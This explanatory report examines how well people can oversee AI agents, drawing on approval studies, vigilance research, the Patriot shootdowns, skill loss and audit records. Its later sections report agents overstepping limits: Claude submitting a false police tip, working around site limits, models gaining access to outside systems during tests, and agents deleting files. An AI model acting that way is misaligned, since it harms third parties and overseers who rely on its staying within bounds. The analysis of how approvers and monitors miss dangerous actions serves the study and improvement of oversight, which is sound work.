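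More capable agents should still need less help. If the neglect time in the example doubled to 40 minutes and reviews stayed at 4 minutes, the fan-out would rise from six to eleven. That would be a gain if the agents made fewer serious mistakes. But the person would have half a second to review each action, so the gain depends on good evidence that the agents have become more reliable.

### Is it enough to check a sample?

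Overseers don't need to check everything an agent does if its mistakes are frequent and minor. Checking a sample works well, as it does for factories testing products and auditors examining accounts. If an agent misspells the customer's name in 5 percent of records, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15 errors. The overseer will almost certainly notice the pattern and can correct its cause, and the errors missed in the meantime do little damage.

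Rare mistakes are harder to rule out by sampling. Suppose the overseer of ten agents checks 300 random actions and finds no faults. If the true fault rate were 1 percent, a sample of that size would contain no faults only about 5 percent of the time, since 0.99 to the 300th power is about 0.05. The fault rate is therefore probably below 1 percent. But ten agents take 7,200 actions an hour, so a rate just under 1 percent would still allow about 72 faults an hour.

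More checking narrows the range slowly. As a rule of thumb, if a run of checks finds no faults, the fault rate is probably below three divided by the number of checks. By this rule, the overseer would need about 21,600 checks without a fault to show that the agents make no more than one fault an hour, which would take 180 hours at 30 seconds per check.

Sampling is also a poor way to catch a single disastrous action. The 300 checks take two and a half hours, during which the agents take 18,000 actions. If one of those actions deletes a company's only copy of its accounts, the chance that the sample includes it is one in 60. Even then, the overseer usually sees the deletion after it has happened, which may help to prevent another but will not recover the accounts.

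A clean sample is also good evidence only about the kind of work it came from. Random checks of Knight's trades in July 2012 would not have revealed the fault in Power Peg, because it was not running. An agent's work can change just as abruptly when its user gives it a new task. An overseer can catch more of the serious errors by checking risky actions more often than harmless ones, but only if the overseer can tell them apart beforehand.

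### How much agents now do

Some AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much their staff use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the human working time. The company also found that a growing number of researchers had four or more agents running at once, counting agents started by other agents.

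That amounts to almost 25 hours of agent activity for each person's eight-hour day. If every 20 minutes of activity needed 4 minutes of attention, as in the example above, supervision would take about five hours of the day. If agents took one action every 5 seconds and each check took 30 seconds, checking every action would take about 149 hours. These rates are only illustrative, but even if the agents were ten times slower, one person could not check every action in an eight-hour day.

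Spending has also risen quickly. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000. The median had reached $2,400 by November, according to OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that this spending has recently doubled about once a month.

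Spending is an imperfect measure of how much there is to review, since a more expensive model may use more computing power per action without taking more actions. OpenAI's researchers are also likely to be among the heaviest users. But the amount of agent work per person at OpenAI has clearly grown much faster than anyone's reading speed.

The agents do not yet run for long without help. OpenAI's September analysis of the previous six months found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen reports that agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour tasks without human help. Their success rate ranged from 79 percent when they monitored training runs to about 25 percent on complex code for running models, so a researcher could sensibly leave an agent alone for much longer when it is monitoring a run than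 when it is writing such code. The intervention figures measure how often people stepped in, which may be more or less often than they needed to.

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks. Reviewing agents' work could well be one of them. Faster agents produce more work for people to check, and unless reviewing also becomes faster, the company must either leave agents idle or leave more of their work unread.

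The supply of computing power is unlikely to hold agents back for long. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch expects the pace to slow. But if the activity in the one-agent example grew 4.6-fold and the person's capacity stayed the same, the share they could review would fall from a sixth to less than 4 percent.

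In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If every 20 minutes of their work needed 4 minutes of human attention, supervising them would take 28 million to 140 million people working full time. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye stress that demand may not keep up with what the hardware could support. Delays in building data centers could also slow the growth. But the same hardware could run almost two billion agents if they used cheaper, more efficient models.

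Figures on how long agents run and how much they cost do not show how much of their work people review. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies also measure how well people oversee agents' actions, and gives a first set of results from Anthropic. This measure would need to include both the share of actions reviewed and the delay before each review. For example, a company that checked every payment a day after its agents sent it could report complete coverage but would be unable to stop any of the payments.

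## Do people catch dangerous actions when they must approve each one?

Human overseers misjudge some actions, which the calculations so far left out. The best direct test of approvers suggests that they let most dangerous commands through. Anthropic published the test in August 2026, a week before the company began to replace human approval as the default way of supervising its programming agent, Claude Code.

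### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code works largely by writing commands, short lines of text that tell a computer to run a program or change a file. By default, it originally asked the user before running each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares asking the user each time with auto mode, in which an AI model decides for the user whether to allow or block each action.

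Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one routine permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was interested in how they answered permission requests.

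They blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also counted the cases in which the two disagreed, and the rest of the breakdown follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

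Testers rarely caught the commands that auto mode missed. They blocked six of the 116 it allowed, or about 5 percent. If either the testers or auto mode could have vetoed a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, only six more than auto mode alone.

Testers also did worse later in a session. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when each planted command appeared. If hasty testers were more likely to get through 50 requests before theirs appeared, part of the drop is due to their haste rather than to fatigue.

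### What a 97 percent approval rate shows

The same article reports that in ordinary use, users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93 percent reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic suggests that a rate this high means many users are approving requests by reflex.

People who approve nearly every request may be approving without reading, but the approval rate cannot show this, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who caught every dangerous request would approve 99.9 percent of requests, and one who never read anything would approve 100 percent.

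Claude Code users refuse about 30 of every 1,000 requests, many more than the perfect reviewer in this example. But people also refuse harmless commands, for instance because they would rather do the job another way, so the figure doesn't show whether the dangerous command is among the 30. To find out, a researcher has to know which requests are dangerous, and planting one is a simple way to know. The experiment is therefore much better evidence than the approval rate.

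The approval rate also covers only the requests that users still see, and many users have reduced how many they see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. About 5 percent allowed every command. Another 43 percent allowed anything run through a general-purpose tool such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files or send data. At some point, 62 percent had either switched the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

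Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and may do different kinds of work in each.

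### How far the result carries

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a commercial reason to want this result. Auto mode interrupts people less, and the company says that business customers who use it complete about 25 percent more code changes. Its article omits the planted commands and the number of harmless commands that auto mode blocked. That number matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by blocking all commands, which would make it useless.

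The testers also had little to lose, since they were not working on their own projects. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle agents' requests. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent ran in a controlled environment, and 31 percent of those who answered the survey's permission questions said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Someone guarding their own company's database might therefore catch more than 13.6 percent. They might also catch less, because people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual, and real mistakes are often less obvious than a command chosen for being clearly dangerous.

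Each tester saw only one planted command. The average is still reliable, because with 1,053 answers chance would shift it by only about two percentage points either way. But one command per tester is not enough to tell whether some people are consistently good at catching dangerous commands, or whether someone who catches one reads the next 50 requests more carefully.

No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11 percent of the commands through. That is a fair warning about auto mode, but it doesn't improve the result for human reviewers.

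The closest independent experiment produced a much higher figure for people. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked, on average, 59.6 percent of those seven.

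Participants' answers varied a lot with the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested step that many people would welcome. Only seven let it announce in public that the user was traveling, and twelve let it read private messages. Excluding the phone call, participants blocked about two-thirds of the unrequested actions.

Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions that named the data, recipient or amount involved, and they made only 18 decisions. More than a third of the actions warranted questioning, which gave participants reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. The 13.6 percent figure therefore doesn't apply to human reviewers in general. But even under Yan's easier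 conditions, people approved two in five of the actions that nobody had requested.

### Fatigue, automation bias and anchoring

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from approving many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one person who complained of having to click something every ten seconds and another who said there was no way to go through all the requests. In the survey, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third of respondents admitted they had become less careful over time. Respondents were describing their own diligence, so they were probably less careful than they said.

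Fatigue could explain why the share of dangerous commands that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment fell from 17 to 5 percent, but not why they missed about five out of six early in the session, when they had seen few requests.

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's suggestions, and it can occur even when people are not tired. A permission request is a suggestion from a system that has usually been right, and it arrives while the user is thinking about something else. *Anchoring* is the tendency to be swayed by an answer seen before working out one's own, and an approver almost always sees the agent's answer first. The office manager in the earlier storage example saw only the agent's proposal to delete a database and had to think of reasons against it, without ever having listed the unused databases.

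Researchers knew of these problems before people had to approve the actions of AI agents. For the 2019 paper *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to use a computer's risk score to help predict whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release and whether borrowers would repay loans. In all the ways they tried presenting the score, participants judged the accuracy of the score and of their own predictions poorly, and did not rely on the score more when it was right than when it was wrong. Participants also responded to the score in racially biased ways. Gaube and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that human oversight can introduce errors and bias.

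A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and co-authors, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled many such experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and combinations tended to do better when the person alone outperformed the AI. The experiments predate today's agents, but the finding bears on the common proposal to let a person overrule a more accurate automated reviewer. If people often overrule the reviewer when it is right, their combined decisions become less accurate.

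However, if either reviewer can block an action and neither can overrule the other, the pair will stop at least as many dangerous actions as the better one alone. The pair will also block more harmless actions and take more of the person's time. In Anthropic's experiment, this arrangement would have caught six more dangerous actions in 1,053 than the better reviewer alone.

### What human approvers still catch

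According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of requests for single actions. A plan is easier to judge against what the user wanted, and it arrives before the work starts, when it is easy to change. The 39 percent shows that people read plans and act on what they read, but not that they catch dangerous ones, since a user may reject a plan just to have it improved. No published test has planted dangers in plans, so no figure compares directly with the 13.6 percent.

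In a cyber test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026, a human reviewer stopped the most serious unsanctioned action by an AI agent. However, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A reviewer examining one proposed change to a familiar project is much more likely to catch a dangerous action than a user answering the eightieth request of the afternoon.

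Anthropic's experiment also leaves out the cases in which a person can contribute the most. Its commands were dangerous on their face, so a reviewer could refuse them based on the text alone. But deleting a company's old order database, for example, would be a mistake if the accountant needs it for the tax return, and an automated reviewer that doesn't know this can't take it into account. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

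### Fewer requests

The obvious fix is to ask for approval less often. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system that does this, in which AI agents run scientific computing jobs. The agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must always ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because doing so could change their own permissions. They must also ask before submitting each job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

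There is little evidence that people judge requests better when they receive fewer of them. In Yan's second group, an AI model approved eight of the harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. Participants blocked 53.9 percent of those seven, no better than the people who answered all 18 requests. A third group set rules in advance and saw about 11 requests each. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on every action. Participants in this third group had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

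A session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to set in, so the benefit could be larger over a working day. But Anthropic's figures suggest the benefit is limited, because even if fatigue caused the whole decline during a session, removing it would only bring testers back to about 17 percent.

A better argument for fewer approval prompts is that people who get too many turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had chosen to let every action through without a prompt, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. Users may still answer poorly when an agent asks five times a day, but they have less reason to turn the prompts off.

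### Review of plans

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 systems that pause an agent to ask for approval, and most of them still ask about individual commands or calls to outside services. The coding agent Devin instead asks the user to approve a plan before it starts and then to review the finished code change.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent that operates a web browser, with 48 participants on live websites. When participants worked from a plan, the agent attempted fewer problematic actions. But once such an action appeared on the screen, plans were much less helpful for stopping it. Reviewing a plan therefore seems to work mainly by letting people correct misunderstandings before the agent acts on them.

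That matches how experienced developers already work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them and found that they set limits and plan with the agent beforehand, and also watch it and review its work. But they may then trust the plan too much. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that some developers treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. An agent can depart from a sound plan while carrying it out, and a person who has approved the plan may be less inclined to check.

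### Deliberate friction

Some designers want to make approval harder. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can continue, such as a question they must answer. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and co-authors found that such steps reduced people's overreliance on AI advice more than explanations did. However, participants tended to dislike the versions that worked best.

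The results for AI plans are less encouraging. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft produced by an AI system. Three of the five contained planted errors. Before judging the work, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

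People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered the what-if questions. That was the only significant difference in overreliance, and neither kind of question did significantly better than no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the people who looked for assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although the group that answered them overrelied on the AI the most. Similarly, participants in Yan's experiment reported high control in every design, including the one in which they blocked the least. A company that chooses its approval screen by user preference could easily pick one that leaves people worse at catching dangerous actions.

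Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having approvers record their own decision before they see the agent's, which addresses anchoring. The office manager could list the databases the company needs to keep before looking at what the agent wants to delete. For a large deletion, this would take a few minutes and might save the order database. Doing this for every action is impractical when an agent acts every five seconds, so it makes sense only for a few important decisions.

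### Independent information

Adding friction to approvals cannot help people who lack the information to judge an action. Approval prompts typically show a command but not its effect on the user's files, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists this as a factor in 31 of its reports. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits every command in the script. Even a user who reads the request carefully cannot tell from it what the script will do.

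A better approval prompt would list the files the action will change or delete, using a source other than the agent. In the storage example, the cloud provider's records could show that someone opens the order database every spring. The manager would learn more from that than from the agent's statement that nobody has opened it for 90 days, although both are true.

Better displays can at least save time. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found the usual step-by-step record of an agent's work cumbersome to check, and their redesigned version reduced the time people spent finding errors in question-answering tasks. That would let one person review more work, but people who find errors faster may still miss as many.

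Most of the other fixes that Mitchell and colleagues propose have not been tested with AI agents. They recommend grouping related actions so that people can review them together, and assigning approval to someone who does not benefit when an action is approved. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether its overseer notices, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test baggage screeners.

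Planted errors would let a company measure how well its own approvers catch errors instead of relying on Anthropic's average. If 20 people each received one harmless planted error a week, the company would have about 1,000 answers after a year, nearly as many as in Anthropic's experiment. It could then try a new prompt or a shorter shift and see whether people caught more errors. Mitchell and colleagues caution that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff rather than improve oversight.

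## Can a person who only monitors step in before harm is done?

A monitor can sometimes step in before harm is done, but the job is hard and gets harder as the system improves. Unlike an approver, who is asked about each action, a monitor has to notice unprompted that something is wrong, often after hours without a problem, and then respond in time.

### Why watching is harder than doing

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines tended to miss more signals the longer they were on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory and published his results in 1948. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one small step each second. A dozen times every half-hour, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and participants had to press a key when they saw this. They missed about 16 percent of the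 jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. Anyone paying attention could easily see the jumps, but they made up only 48 of about 7,200 movements. Someone watching an AI agent has a harder task, because a harmful action may look much like the harmless ones.

Besides getting bored, operators who only monitor a process lose the skill to run it by hand. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider its operator unreliable, then leave that same operator to do whatever they could not automate. Usually this means watching for failures and taking over when one occurs. The operator then has to take over with less skill, just when something unusual is happening and the work demands more skill than normal.

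Monitors also lack a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge described operators of manually controlled plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out how the process was behaving. A monitor who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

Lisanne Bainbridge's most serious objection to human monitoring, in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), concerns machines that are used because they make decisions better or faster than people can. A person cannot check in real time that each of these decisions is correct, so "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". The monitor can only judge at a more general level whether the machine's decisions seem acceptable. An automatic alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

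Bainbridge also saw that the first people to monitor an automated process rely on skills they learned by running it themselves, and that their successors will not have those skills. Many of the programmers who now supervise coding agents learned to program without agents.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who monitor an automated process instead of doing the work tend to lose awareness as well as skill, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in a 1995 experiment in which people chose routes for car journeys. Some participants chose without help. The others used a simulated expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's advice. Depending on the group, the system recommended routes, chose one and waited for consent, chose one and went ahead unless the person vetoed it, or decided by itself. Then the system failed, and everyone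 had to choose alone.

After the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand. Those under full automation had taken in the basic facts about as well as anyone else, but they had a poorer understanding of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing of information, and that people lost less awareness if they kept some part in the decisions.

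Choosing routes in a laboratory is very different from running a power plant, but later experiments had similar results. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and co-authors combined the results of 18 of these experiments. They found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced people's workload, but made people worse at coping when the automation failed. People were most likely to cope worse once a system went beyond analyzing information and began to select actions, as AI agents constantly do.

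### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, although people were supervising it both times. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computers classify them and calculate how to intercept them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must give the command to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the manufacturer, Raytheon, has described the system as automated with a human override.

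On the night of March 22, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a radar symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and no answer came. The object met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew, who had about one minute to decide, fired. They hit a British Tornado jet returning to base in Kuwait, and both airmen died. This account comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, which found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement.

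The British inquiry found several causes, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament (Hansard, 2004). The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, and the criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had probably lost power while appearing to the airmen to work normally, and that the inquiry also criticized the Patriot crew's training and firing doctrine. It added that the battery was largely cut off from other units because vital communications gear was still on its way to the region.

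The crew had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and nearly everything the crew knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check. The American investigation found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

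Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Patriot system had misidentified his jet as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, crews had kept their launchers on standby since the first accident. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare for a decision about whether to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

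The general in charge of the Army's air defense branch asked for a review of how crews worked with the Patriot missile system. He was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and an "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for 35 years, later wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". According to Breaking Defense, which quotes him, two of the 11 Patriot launches in the 2003 war hit allied aircraft.

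The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that there had been about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, if a system caught every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, half of its alarms would be false. A crew trained to trust the alarms would fire at friendly aircraft as often as at missiles. Somebody watching an agent has the opposite difficulty, since the agent usually raises no alarm. In both cases, serious errors are so rare that trusting the machine nearly always seems to work.

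### Do experienced users watch better or trust more?

Users of AI agents usually have time to pause the agent and check what it is doing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how often they do so. When it was published in February, Claude Code still asked for approval by default. New users let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

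Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy, from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole.

People most often interrupted Claude to correct it or give it missing technical context (32 percent of cases), which suggests that they were following the work. But 17 percent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and another 7 percent because the user already had enough help. Preventing harm was not a common reason, although some of the corrections may have prevented it.

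Interruptions could also rise without anyone watching more closely. A user who approves each action can correct the agent when it asks for approval, so has less need to interrupt. Once those requests stop, interrupting is the only way to correct the agent before the turn ends. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have always differed from those who gave up after ten.

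Nobody knows how many serious mistakes occurred in the 91 percent of turns that experienced users left alone, so the interruption rate, like the approval rate, doesn't show how well people oversee the system. If these users' harder tasks produced twice as many mistakes, interrupting almost twice as often would mean they caught roughly the same share as before. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while success on the hardest tasks doubled. A drop in interruptions can therefore be a better sign than a rise.

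The figures show that experienced users still pay attention, but growing trust could explain the figures at least as well as growing skill. A proper test would plant harmless errors in runs that proceed without approval and record how long people take to notice them.

The time available for noticing a problem also varies widely. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of turns last over 45 minutes. If the system acts every five seconds, a monitor would have to follow about nine actions in a median turn and more than 540 in one of the longest. According to a later Anthropic analysis, average use of Claude Code is 20 hours a week, so someone who monitored all of it would be doing Mackworth's task for half the working week.

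Anthropic acknowledges that these figures come from programming, where work is easier to check than in many other fields. Across the wider range of agents built on its models, it estimated that only 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible. But the ten agents in the earlier example take 7,200 actions an hour, so at that percentage about 58 actions an hour would be irreversible.

### The false police tip

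If nobody steps in during a run, somebody may still find the mistake in the records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, gives an idea of how well this works at a company that tries. Anthropic found that Claude had taken actions it should not have on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. These actions included submitting sensitive forms. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company attributes most of the cases to "persistence", which means working around an obstacle when Claude should stop.

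The best-known case began at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model, was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in and sent the tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. According to Anthropic's statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

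Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did no known damage, because a spam filter unrelated to Anthropic's oversight had kept it from reaching the detectives. Without the filter, they could have spent 11 weeks looking for a witness who did not exist.

A live monitor would have needed to catch the mistake after Claude filled in the form but before it sent it, probably within a few seconds. A rule against submitting forms would have been more useful, and the review led to stronger measures of that sort. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*) and is changing Claude's training. It has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most of its internal use of agents, according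 to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

### What logs and audits can repair

A complete log lets investigators work out what happened, tell the people affected and change the system so that it doesn't happen again. They can also repair some damage if they look soon enough. In the storage example, the database could be restored for 30 days, and an audit as slow as the one that found the police tip would have discovered that it was missing six weeks after that period ended. Some harm can't be repaired however soon it is found. If an agent emails a customer's medical details to the wrong person, investigators can use the log to identify the recipient, but they can't make that person forget the details.

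Audits can also miss incidents by leaving out relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for a more serious kind of problem, in which models had gained access to outside computer systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, and found three incidents, but it missed a batch of relevant transcripts. Staff came across them in August while preparing records for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident from January.

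Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further incidents of that severity. A person spending one minute on each transcript would need about 4,000 working years to read them all, and 77 to read just the 9.2 million. At this scale, human auditors can examine only what an automated search selects. Nineteen days after publishing the results, Anthropic discovered the police tip, which it considers a much less severe kind of case.

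Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking an agent's summary of its work against the raw log of its actions, because the two sometimes differ. An auditor who reads only the summaries relies on the agent for the information needed to judge it, much as the Patriot crew relied on their system.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and go further, arguing that overseeing an agent damages the abilities that oversight requires. The person does less of the work, so they practice less and understand less of what is happening. They rely more on shortcuts, such as treating fluent writing or a passed test as proof that the work is right. Because the agent usually does well, the shortcuts seem to work, and the person checks even less.

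Their most original claim is that this decline could also affect the agent. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve of their work. If a tired overseer approves a bad plan because it reads well, instead of correcting the system by withholding approval as an alert overseer would, the system is trained to treat the plan as good. Training on many such approvals would favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer less likely to look closely. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval stops being a reliable sign that somebody has checked the work.

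Parts of this loop are well documented, such as people's tendency to prefer models that agree with them. But Mitchell and colleagues call the whole loop potential, and nobody seems to have demonstrated it in an agent that people use. They also mention that developers are moving toward feedback from AI models, which they take as a further reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting these systems. But this shift would also weaken the loop, because tired people's approvals would have less influence on training.

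The evidence of skill loss is stronger. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 percent in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4 percent in the three months after. The doctors' situation in these procedures resembles that of a monitor who has to take over when the automation is unavailable.

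The study was observational, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workloads could explain some of the drop. The doctors also performed the procedure themselves with AI assistance, a more active role than monitoring. If their skills still declined, people who only monitor might lose more skill, but the study cannot show that.

An older experiment suggests that pilots lose mental skills before manual ones. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, even though many rarely practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out the next step and recognizing instrument failures, which are the kinds of skills a monitor mostly depends on.

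People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills it requires. In a randomized experiment published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an overseer most needs.

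Together these studies are good evidence that people lose or fail to gain skills when a machine does part of the work, but they do not show that overseeing is harmful in itself. The phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" also combines fatigue, which sets in within an hour and goes away with rest, with loss of skill, which develops over months and is reversed only by practice.

### Rest, practice and better displays

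To reduce fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and rotation between different kinds of work. European rules already limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by a break of at least ten minutes from the screen. A company could apply the same limit to people watching agents, though it would need more staff.

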